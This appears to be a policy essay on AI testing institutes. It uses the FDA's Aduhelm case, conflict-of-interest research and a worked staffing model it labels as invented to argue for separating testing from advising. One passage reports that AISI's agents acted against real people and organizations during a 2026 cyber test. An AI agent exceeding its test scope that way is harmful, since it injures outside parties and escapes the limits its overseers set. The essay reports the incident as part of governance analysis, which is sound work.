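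From the middle of 2019, FDA staff worked with Biogen to interpret the conflicting results for its Alzheimer's drug. Billy Dunn, the head of the agency's neuroscience office, was closely involved. The FDA had a decent reason to cooperate, because the results were hard to interpret and no new type of Alzheimer's drug had reached American patients since 2003. But the cooperation continued into the public review. The FDA and Biogen wrote a joint briefing document for the advisory committee meeting of November 6, 2020, although each side usually writes its own. The document put the dissent of an FDA statistician, who thought the evidence did not support approval, in an appendix.

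The advisers voted on whether the successful trial, by itself, was strong evidence that the drug worked. One voted yes, eight voted no and two were uncertain. They also voted on whether the trial could serve as the main evidence in light of everything else. Ten voted no and one was uncertain.

On June 7, 2021, the FDA approved the drug anyway by a different route, accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market based on an indirect measure that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The measure was the removal of amyloid. FDA staff had told the committee that they were not relying on amyloid in that way, so the advisers never voted on the argument that led to approval. Three of them, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Aaron Kesselheim, resigned within days. Kesselheim called the approval probably the worst such decision in recent American history. He also co-wrote several of the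 studies of FDA committees discussed earlier, though that doesn't make their counts wrong.

In December 2022, after an 18-month investigation, two US House committees reported that the FDA and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges about the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in the year from July 2019. The committees could not establish the true number because the FDA had not kept proper records. They called the review process atypical and found that the FDA had considered the drug for ordinary approval for nine months, then switched to accelerated approval after about three weeks' review. They also found that the FDA had approved it for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only in people at the early stages. The FDA replied that its decision rested on the science and that frequent contact with companies is part of its job.

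Medicare restricted coverage to patients in clinical trials, few people took the drug, and Biogen discontinued it in 2024. None of this proves that the joint work caused the approval. Dunn may have believed in the drug from the start and might have pressed for its approval without the joint work. The harm is that nobody can now tell, because the people who assessed the evidence had spent a year helping the company present it.

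The House committees asked the FDA to record all substantive contacts with drug companies and to set rules for joint briefing documents. Both recommendations apply to AI testing almost unchanged. AISI's staff help developers fix the weaknesses they find. This work is useful, but after some months a tester may want the model to do well. A tester who helped with a fix should not judge whether it worked.

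### Financial ties and votes

Financial ties to a company are easier to study than closeness to it. Genevieve Pham-Kanter, in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (Milbank Quarterly, 2014), compared the declared interests of 1,379 members of drug committees with 15,739 of their votes from 1997 to 2011. The last column below converts her odds ratios into probabilities for a question on which a member with no ties has an even chance of siding with the drug's maker.

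| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a favorable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| The drug's maker and its competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 54% |
| The drug's maker only | 1.49 | 60% |
| The drug's maker only, as a member of its advisory board | 4.97 | 83% |

Members of drug advisory committees who took money from several companies voted much like members who took none. Bias toward a company appeared among members with ties only to that company, and was strongest among those who had advised it. Companies may choose advisers who already like their drugs, so the money may not have changed anyone's views, but either way an official relying on the vote gets a biased result.

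The effect on decisions is probably smaller. In a 2006 JAMA study of 221 FDA meetings, Peter Lurie and colleagues found that excluding members with conflicts of interest would have made most vote margins less favorable to the drug but would not have reversed any majority. But one person's bias matters less on a committee of a dozen than in an AI test that may depend on three people or a minister's briefing that may depend on one.

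Pham-Kanter's contrast between one tie and several needs care when applied to AI. A vote for a drug helps one company, often at its competitors' expense, so a committee member paid by all of them has little reason to favor any. The same is true of a test that ranks one developer's model against another's. But a law that forced every developer to delay its launches would hurt all of them, so ties to several would give a member more reason to oppose it. A tester who holds shares in several AI companies might therefore be fit to evaluate one company's model but not to advise on regulating the industry.

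### Staff who come from the companies

The institutes can't avoid hiring former employees of the companies they test. The methods for training and breaking large models developed mostly inside a few companies, and someone who has worked there knows where a model's hidden abilities are likely to be. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung had also worked at OpenAI. A ban on former employees would leave an institute less able to catch a company that had submitted a deliberately weakened version of its model.

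Neither country seems to have published a conflict rule written for AI testers, so the general rules for officials apply.

| | US federal staff | UK civil servants |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Staff may not work on a matter that affects a company they own shares in. They may hold up to $15,000 in a listed company. | Staff declare relevant shares, and the department decides whether they may keep them. |
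| Former employer | Staff normally stay out of its cases for one year, unless an ethics official permits otherwise. | The department decides case by case. |
| Later jobs | Staff may never represent a new employer to the government on a specific case they handled. Senior staff may not lobby their old agency for a year. | Senior staff need permission for up to two years, and the government can attach conditions. |

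The FDA bars its reviewers, among others, from owning shares in companies that it significantly regulates. That is the right rule for AI testers too, but it is harder to follow when the shares are in a private company, because selling them may require the company's consent. Britain used a workable version in 2023, when the investor Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce that turned into AISI and agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that build foundation models.

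A contract with a former employer can compromise a tester as much as shares in the company can. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former staff from the agreements. Anyone who joins an institute should have to show that they aren't bound by such an agreement, because it would prevent them from advising on the company.

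Recusal, or staying out of cases that involve a conflict of interest, is the usual remedy, but it works badly in a small office. A former Anthropic employee who can't work on Anthropic's models also can't work on most comparisons, because they nearly always include one. A more practical rule would let them build and run tests that apply to every developer, while someone else scores their old employer's model and signs the result. They would also stay out of any recommendation about that company for two years. Collin Burns's removal in April 2026 suggested that the rule has to be written down beforehand.

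Conflicts over future jobs are the hardest to regulate, because no form records a tester's hope of joining a developer. American law requires officials to stay out of a company's cases once they start negotiating for a job there. Britain handled a more senior case loosely. In 2026 Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to go on chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In a letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the House of Commons science committee asked the minister what conflict-of-interest assessment had been done beforehand, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to manage.

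A long ban on industry jobs would deter recruits who already accept lower pay. The institute could instead require staff to wait six months, on full salary, before joining a company whose model they tested in the previous year. This would cost half a year's salary for each such departure, which seems reasonable.

### Terms for a mandate

A legal right of access does the most to separate testing from advising, since testers who can't lose access to the models have less reason to hold back advice. The law should give testers the version planned for release and a copy without its outer safeguards, set a minimum testing period of perhaps four weeks, and fine companies that refuse. It won't override a request from Washington to withhold access, so Britain would also need an agreement with the United States that AISI keeps its access while American agencies carry out their own review.

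Until such a law passes, the mandate can forbid staff to accept access on terms that restrict advice. A developer could have five working days to mark trade secrets and unfixed weaknesses in a draft. It would have no say over the conclusions, what the institute tells ministers or legislators, or the timing of either. The institute should publish the agreements and list any model it asked for and did not get. Some companies may refuse to sign, but the public would at least know. Obernolte's bill, by contrast, would limit what officials can do with the center's advice, because it would ban them from regulating developers with information the developers have shared.

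The third choice is to have people other than the testers negotiate access. At the FDA, a project manager is normally a company's point of contact, but in the Aduhelm case scientists still dealt with Biogen directly, so a rule like this also needs a log of every contact. The negotiators should not see draft findings, or they will be tempted to ask for gentler ones just before a renewal. Testers would talk to the company's engineers about the model and leave everything else to the negotiators. AISI could assign two or three people to this. The American center has fewer staff to spare and could ask NIST's lawyers instead.

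## Dividing staff time and checking that the division works

Staff who negotiate access, brief ministers or answer legislators' letters could spend that time running tests instead. The worked example below shows how to weigh these uses of time. Its numbers are invented except where noted.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an institute has 100 technical staff and a major evaluation takes four staff-years. If everyone tests, the institute completes 25 evaluations a year. If a share s of staff time goes to advice, it completes 25(1 − s). Each evaluation then has some chance of changing a government decision:

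0.8 − 0.6e^(−10s)

With no advice at all, the chance is 20%, because a few officials will read a report and act on it unaided. More advice raises the chance toward a ceiling of 80%, since some decisions will go the other way however good the briefing is. The 10 sets the speed. Moving seven people from testing to advice closes about half of the remaining gap, so the first seven raise the chance from 20% to 50% and the next seven raise it to 65%. Multiplying the two parts gives the number of decisions changed per year:

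25(1 − s)(0.8 − 0.6e^(−10s))

With no staff time spent on advice, the institute changes 5.0 decisions. Moving ten people to advice means two and a half fewer evaluations but raises the number of changed decisions to 13.0. That number peaks at 14.4, when about 19% of staff time goes to advice. Beyond that, each extra adviser lowers it, because the loss from fewer tests outweighs the gain in persuasion.

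This version assumes that advising does not harm the institute's reputation. If officials instead trust its findings less as its testers spend more time advising, the simplest adjustment is to multiply by (1 − s) again, so that spending a fifth of staff time on advice makes officials ignore a fifth of the findings they would otherwise have acted on. With this change, the peak falls to about 12.1 decisions, near s = 0.14.

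The institute could also have some staff do all the advising and no testing. This would leave the testers' credibility intact, but these liaison staff would answer a minister's harder questions less well because they had not run the tests. If that lowers the ceiling from 80% to 70% and the starting point stays at 20%, the peak is about 12.7 decisions. With a ceiling of 65%, it is about 11.8.

| Share of time on advice | Evaluations | Testers advise, no credibility loss | Testers advise, credibility loss | Liaison staff, 70% ceiling | Liaison staff, 65% ceiling |
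|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10% | 22.5 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 11.6 | 10.9 |
| 14% | 21.5 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| 19% | 20.3 | 14.4 | 11.7 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| 30% | 17.5 | 13.5 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 12.5 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 8.1 |

If testers lose credibility by advising, the best structure depends on a few percentage points in the ceiling on the follow rate. Liaison staff do better at a ceiling of 70%, testers do better at 65%, and the two are equal at about 66.5%. Nobody can measure a ceiling that precisely. Even for the FDA, where hundreds of votes were available, one study found a follow rate of 78% and another found 88%. An official who claims that a model like this proves the case for a separate advisory unit has probably chosen a ceiling that gives that result.

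The exact share of staff time given to advice matters less. Giving it between 14% and 18% comes within 3% of the best result in all four versions. Giving it no time is the worst choice, or tied for worst, in each.

### Evidence and guesses

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 100 | AISI reports more than 100 |
| Cost of a major evaluation | 4 staff-years | Guess, roughly consistent with AISI's output |
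| Ceiling when testers advise | 80% | FDA follow rates, which measure agreement and not influence |
| Chance with no advice | 20% | Guess |
| Speed at which advice works | 10 | Guess |
| Credibility loss | Proportional to s | Guess, probably too harsh for mild advice |
| Ceiling for liaison staff | 65% or 70% | Guess |

Some of these inputs affect how many decisions change but not the best share of staff time to spend on advice. For example, doubling the staff time each evaluation takes halves the number of decisions changed. The FDA's figures surely exaggerate influence, but this doesn't affect the best share either. If only a quarter of the decisions that match a finding changed because of it, every number in the table would shrink by three-quarters and the peaks would stay at the same shares.

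How fast advice works matters much more. If it works half as fast, the best share for testers who lose no credibility rises from 19% to about 25%, and if it works twice as fast, the share falls to about 13%. No study has measured this speed for any government body.

The only evidence for the credibility loss comes from the experiments on university scientists, which did not test whether officials ignore measurements from someone who also gives advice. If each tenth of staff time spent on advice reduced the institute's influence by 7% instead of 10%, testers would do as well as liaison staff with a 70% ceiling.

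An institute could replace the worst guesses with data. It could randomly assign non-urgent findings to get either a full briefing or only a written report, then record a year later whether officials used them. Under the example's assumptions, with 12 findings in each group, officials would act on eight or nine of the briefed findings and two or three of the others. A gap that large would probably show up within a year or two. If there were no gap, the institute could send most of its advisers back to testing.

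### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that every month is alike, but work at the AI Security Institute (AISI) was very uneven in 2026. In August, AISI reported that its agents had acted against real people and organizations during a cyber test, and it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), several teams worked on tighter internet controls and live monitoring, and AISI could not resume most testing until around the start of October.

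Political emergencies are disruptive but take relatively little staff time. If 30 people stop their other work for two weeks to brief ministers, the institute loses a little over one staff-year, or less than a third of an evaluation. But those 30 are likely to be the people testing the model that caused the alarm. A mandate should therefore name a small reserve of perhaps five people who work on tools and methods in quiet weeks and can take over either testing or briefing in a crisis.

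The formula also leaves out what testers learn by advising, such as which decisions are still open and therefore what to test next. If direct contact made each evaluation 5% more likely to bear on a real decision, it would cancel the advantage of liaison staff with a 70% ceiling. Liaison staff can pass questions back, but some will not reach the testers.

Another problem with the formula is that it makes influence depend on the share of staff who advise, although a government has about as many ministers and departments to brief whether its institute is large or small. If influence depends on the number of advisers instead, an institute with 30 technical staff does best with eight or nine of them (28%) advising, and changes about 2.9 decisions a year. Under the original formula, it would have changed 4.3 with 19% advising. A small institute therefore needs a larger share of its staff to get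 the same influence, and is harmed most by having advisers who don't test.

### Who does what at AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 200 staff in research, engineering, policy, operations, delivery and national security, according to its job advertisement *Director AISI*. Another of its advertisements, *Deputy Director Research Unit (Artificial Intelligence)*, lists about 120 researchers, engineers and programme managers in the Research Unit, which builds and runs the tests. The advertisements don't break down the remaining 80 or so, so the number who advise is unknown.

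If 19 of them did, AISI would already have the liaison staff of the worked example without taking anyone off testing. With 100 testers, 19 extra liaison staff and a 70% ceiling, the institute would change 15.6 decisions a year, which is better than any option in the table. This would cost 19 more salaries, but people who understand government are easier to hire than people who can break into an AI model.

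AISI's output gives a rough check on how much staff time an evaluation takes. *Our 2025 year in review*, by its then director (Beaumont, 2025), puts the number of models tested in two years at more than 30, or about 15 a year. If 100 people had done nothing else, each model would have taken almost seven staff-years. The true figure must be lower, because AISI had fewer technical staff at first and they also did other research, including a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants. Four staff-years per model is therefore plausible.

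Beaumont described the advisory work more vaguely, as "multiple exercises and briefings" with national security partners and other parts of government. This was one item in a list of ten achievements, and most of the others concerned research, testing or tools. Such a list is a poor guide to how AISI's staff spend their time, but it is the closest thing to a published account.

The same advertisements show that the two jobs overlap at every level, from AISI's leaders to its research scientists. AISI's director and chief research officer are equals, with the director running policy, national security and operations and the chief research officer running the science. But the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* also describes the postholder as one of the government's "principal sources of technical judgement", with a duty to advise ministers on public policy. The AI Security Institute's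 *Workstream Lead* calls for someone who can turn research into "actionable insight for decision-makers", and the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist* includes work that "bridges science, engineering, and policy".

People also move between the jobs. Nate Burnikell, who signed the November letter to Burnham alongside de Zoete, used to lead AISI's research and evaluation teams as deputy director of the Research Unit. He is now chief strategy officer, according to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*. This seems a good arrangement because he knows how the tests work but no longer has to run them.

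The job advertisement for the director shows that the government expects the director to make recommendations, which the 2023 policy paper left open. Candidates must be "comfortable making high-stakes recommendations" and must hold difficult positions with senior people when the evidence warrants it. This expectation does not appear in the mandate, where Parliament and the companies would look for it.

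### Who does what at the American center

CAISI had a longer list of tasks and far fewer people. NIST's March 27 slides for its outside advisers list four kinds of evaluation: general capabilities, national security, quick assessments of new Chinese models, and the security of AI agents (NIST, 2026). The center was also writing guidelines on automated testing, agent security and how developers can stop rivals from copying their models. It chaired a taskforce on national security testing that included the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. It also had to read about 400 responses to a request for information on AI agents.

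The slides include a question for the advisers about how NIST could recruit talented AI researchers faster, but they contain no staff numbers. The workload grew again in May, when new agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI brought the number of American developers with agreements to five. Outside partners such as Scale AI help by building some of the tests, but CAISI still had only dozens of staff, and chairing a taskforce of agencies takes senior people's time. If the reasoning about small institutes is right, an American tester probably spends a larger share of the week on other offices' questions than a British one does.

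### Signs that the division is failing

Even at an institute with a good mandate, testers can slowly become lobbyists or advisers whom nobody consults. Five signs of this are worth tracking. The warning levels below are judgment calls, and an institute should revise them once it has two years of data.

| Sign | What to measure | When to worry |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions never cite the findings | Share of findings that a written government decision cites within a year | Below 20%, the rate the example assumes with no advisers |
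| Reports stall after ministers see them | Days from a minister's first sight of a report to publication, for welcome and unwelcome results | Unwelcome results take twice as long |
| Publication is one-sided | Share of completed tests published, by developer's country and by result | The institute publishes one group half as often as another |
| Recommendations have no test behind them | Share of recommendations that cite a numbered test or state that they rest on judgment | Any that do neither |
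| Staff leave early | Technical staff who leave before their terms end, and where they go | Several leave after the same dispute |

The British government has often said that it uses AISI's work. The *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* promises that the report will "inform policy decisions", and in January 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that AISI's research is advice the government takes "very seriously" (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*). Neither statement included an example. The annual report of AISI's former department, DSIT (2026), lists AISI under the goal of "technology you can trust". The only indicator for that goal is the share of adults who come across potentially harmful content online (66% in mid-2025), which would not show whether AISI's influence had changed.

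Ministers can cite a finding after they have made a decision, so the log of citations should also record which way officials were leaning before they saw it. The log must also cover classified decisions, with only the totals made public.

The shortest publication delay on record is for the directors' letter to Burnham, which reached him on a Sunday and appeared on the government's website at 3:24 on Monday afternoon. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 was published nine days after the date on its cover. Neither result embarrassed the government that published it, so the comparison still needs figures for unwelcome findings. An institute should also be concerned if it has never had an unwelcome finding.

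**One-sided publication.** The center's last six assessments of particular companies' models all concerned Chinese companies. If it tested equal numbers of American and Chinese models and published at random, this would happen about one time in 64. The center's instructions and agreements explain at least part of the pattern. NIST's slides quote the administration's 2025 AI plan, which tells the center to publish, as appropriate, evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. The same slides list "confidential sharing of evaluation results" as a feature of the center's agreements with leading AI labs. Staff could follow both honestly and still give the public a lopsided picture, so an auditor should look for bias in the instructions as well as in the staff.

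The number of untested recommendations needs the most care of these measures, because some good advice has no test behind it. The forecasts in the directors' letter were untested, yet they were the part Burnham most needed. The rule should only require advisers to label judgment as judgment, and the measure should count the untested recommendations that lack that label.

A simple count of departures would mislead at both institutes. AISI hired some specialists under an exception to open competition, which departments use to bring in rare skills "for a fixed period", according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Some people will therefore leave because their terms are up. In Washington, the count should list staff on probation separately, since they are easy to dismiss and made up most of the office in March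 2025, as Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) reported.

The number of departures from a small group also varies a lot by chance. If 15 of 100 testers leave in a normal year, chance alone could produce anything from about 8 to 22 departures. When and why people leave is more informative than how many do, so someone outside the institute should confidentially interview everyone who leaves early.

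### Who should check, and how often

The institute can't audit itself, and the department above it is the most likely source of several of these problems. In Britain, the best candidate for an outside auditor is the National Audit Office, which works for Parliament and is independent of the government and the civil service. Its head is an officer of the House of Commons, according to the *NAO Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26* (National Audit Office, 2026). It already audits departments' accounts and examines whether they spend money well. It also keeps a public tracker of every recommendation in its reports since April 2019 (National Audit Office, *Cross-government*), and could run a similar one for AISI's findings and advice.

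The law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of a policy. This restriction suits the job, because the auditor has to check whether the government considered a finding, not whether it chose wisely. But few auditors can tell whether a test plan avoids the dangerous cases, so testers from another country's institute should rerun a few evaluations every two years and read the plans for any planned evaluations that nobody ran.

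A parliamentary committee should receive the audit but would struggle to carry it out, since in 2026 one waited almost two months for AISI to answer a request for a meeting. An auditor with a legal right to documents could get them without waiting for a meeting.

In the United States the equivalent is the GAO, which works for Congress and whose head the president cannot dismiss alone. The Commerce Department's inspector general could act faster, but the firings of inspectors general in January 2025 showed that the post has little protection. The GAO would need security clearances to review the cyber and weapons tests. It would also need a clause in the center's statute giving it access to unpublished tests, because the center could otherwise withhold the results on the grounds that they belong to the companies.

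The institute should publish the raw counts every quarter, and the auditor should check them once a year. The auditor should also hear within a week if an official asks for a change to a finding, a report misses its publication date, or a director leaves within a year of starting. This rule would have triggered two reviews of the American center between April and July 2026, when it lost Burns and then Fall. Collecting the counts might take two people's time, or about half an evaluation a year in the worked example.
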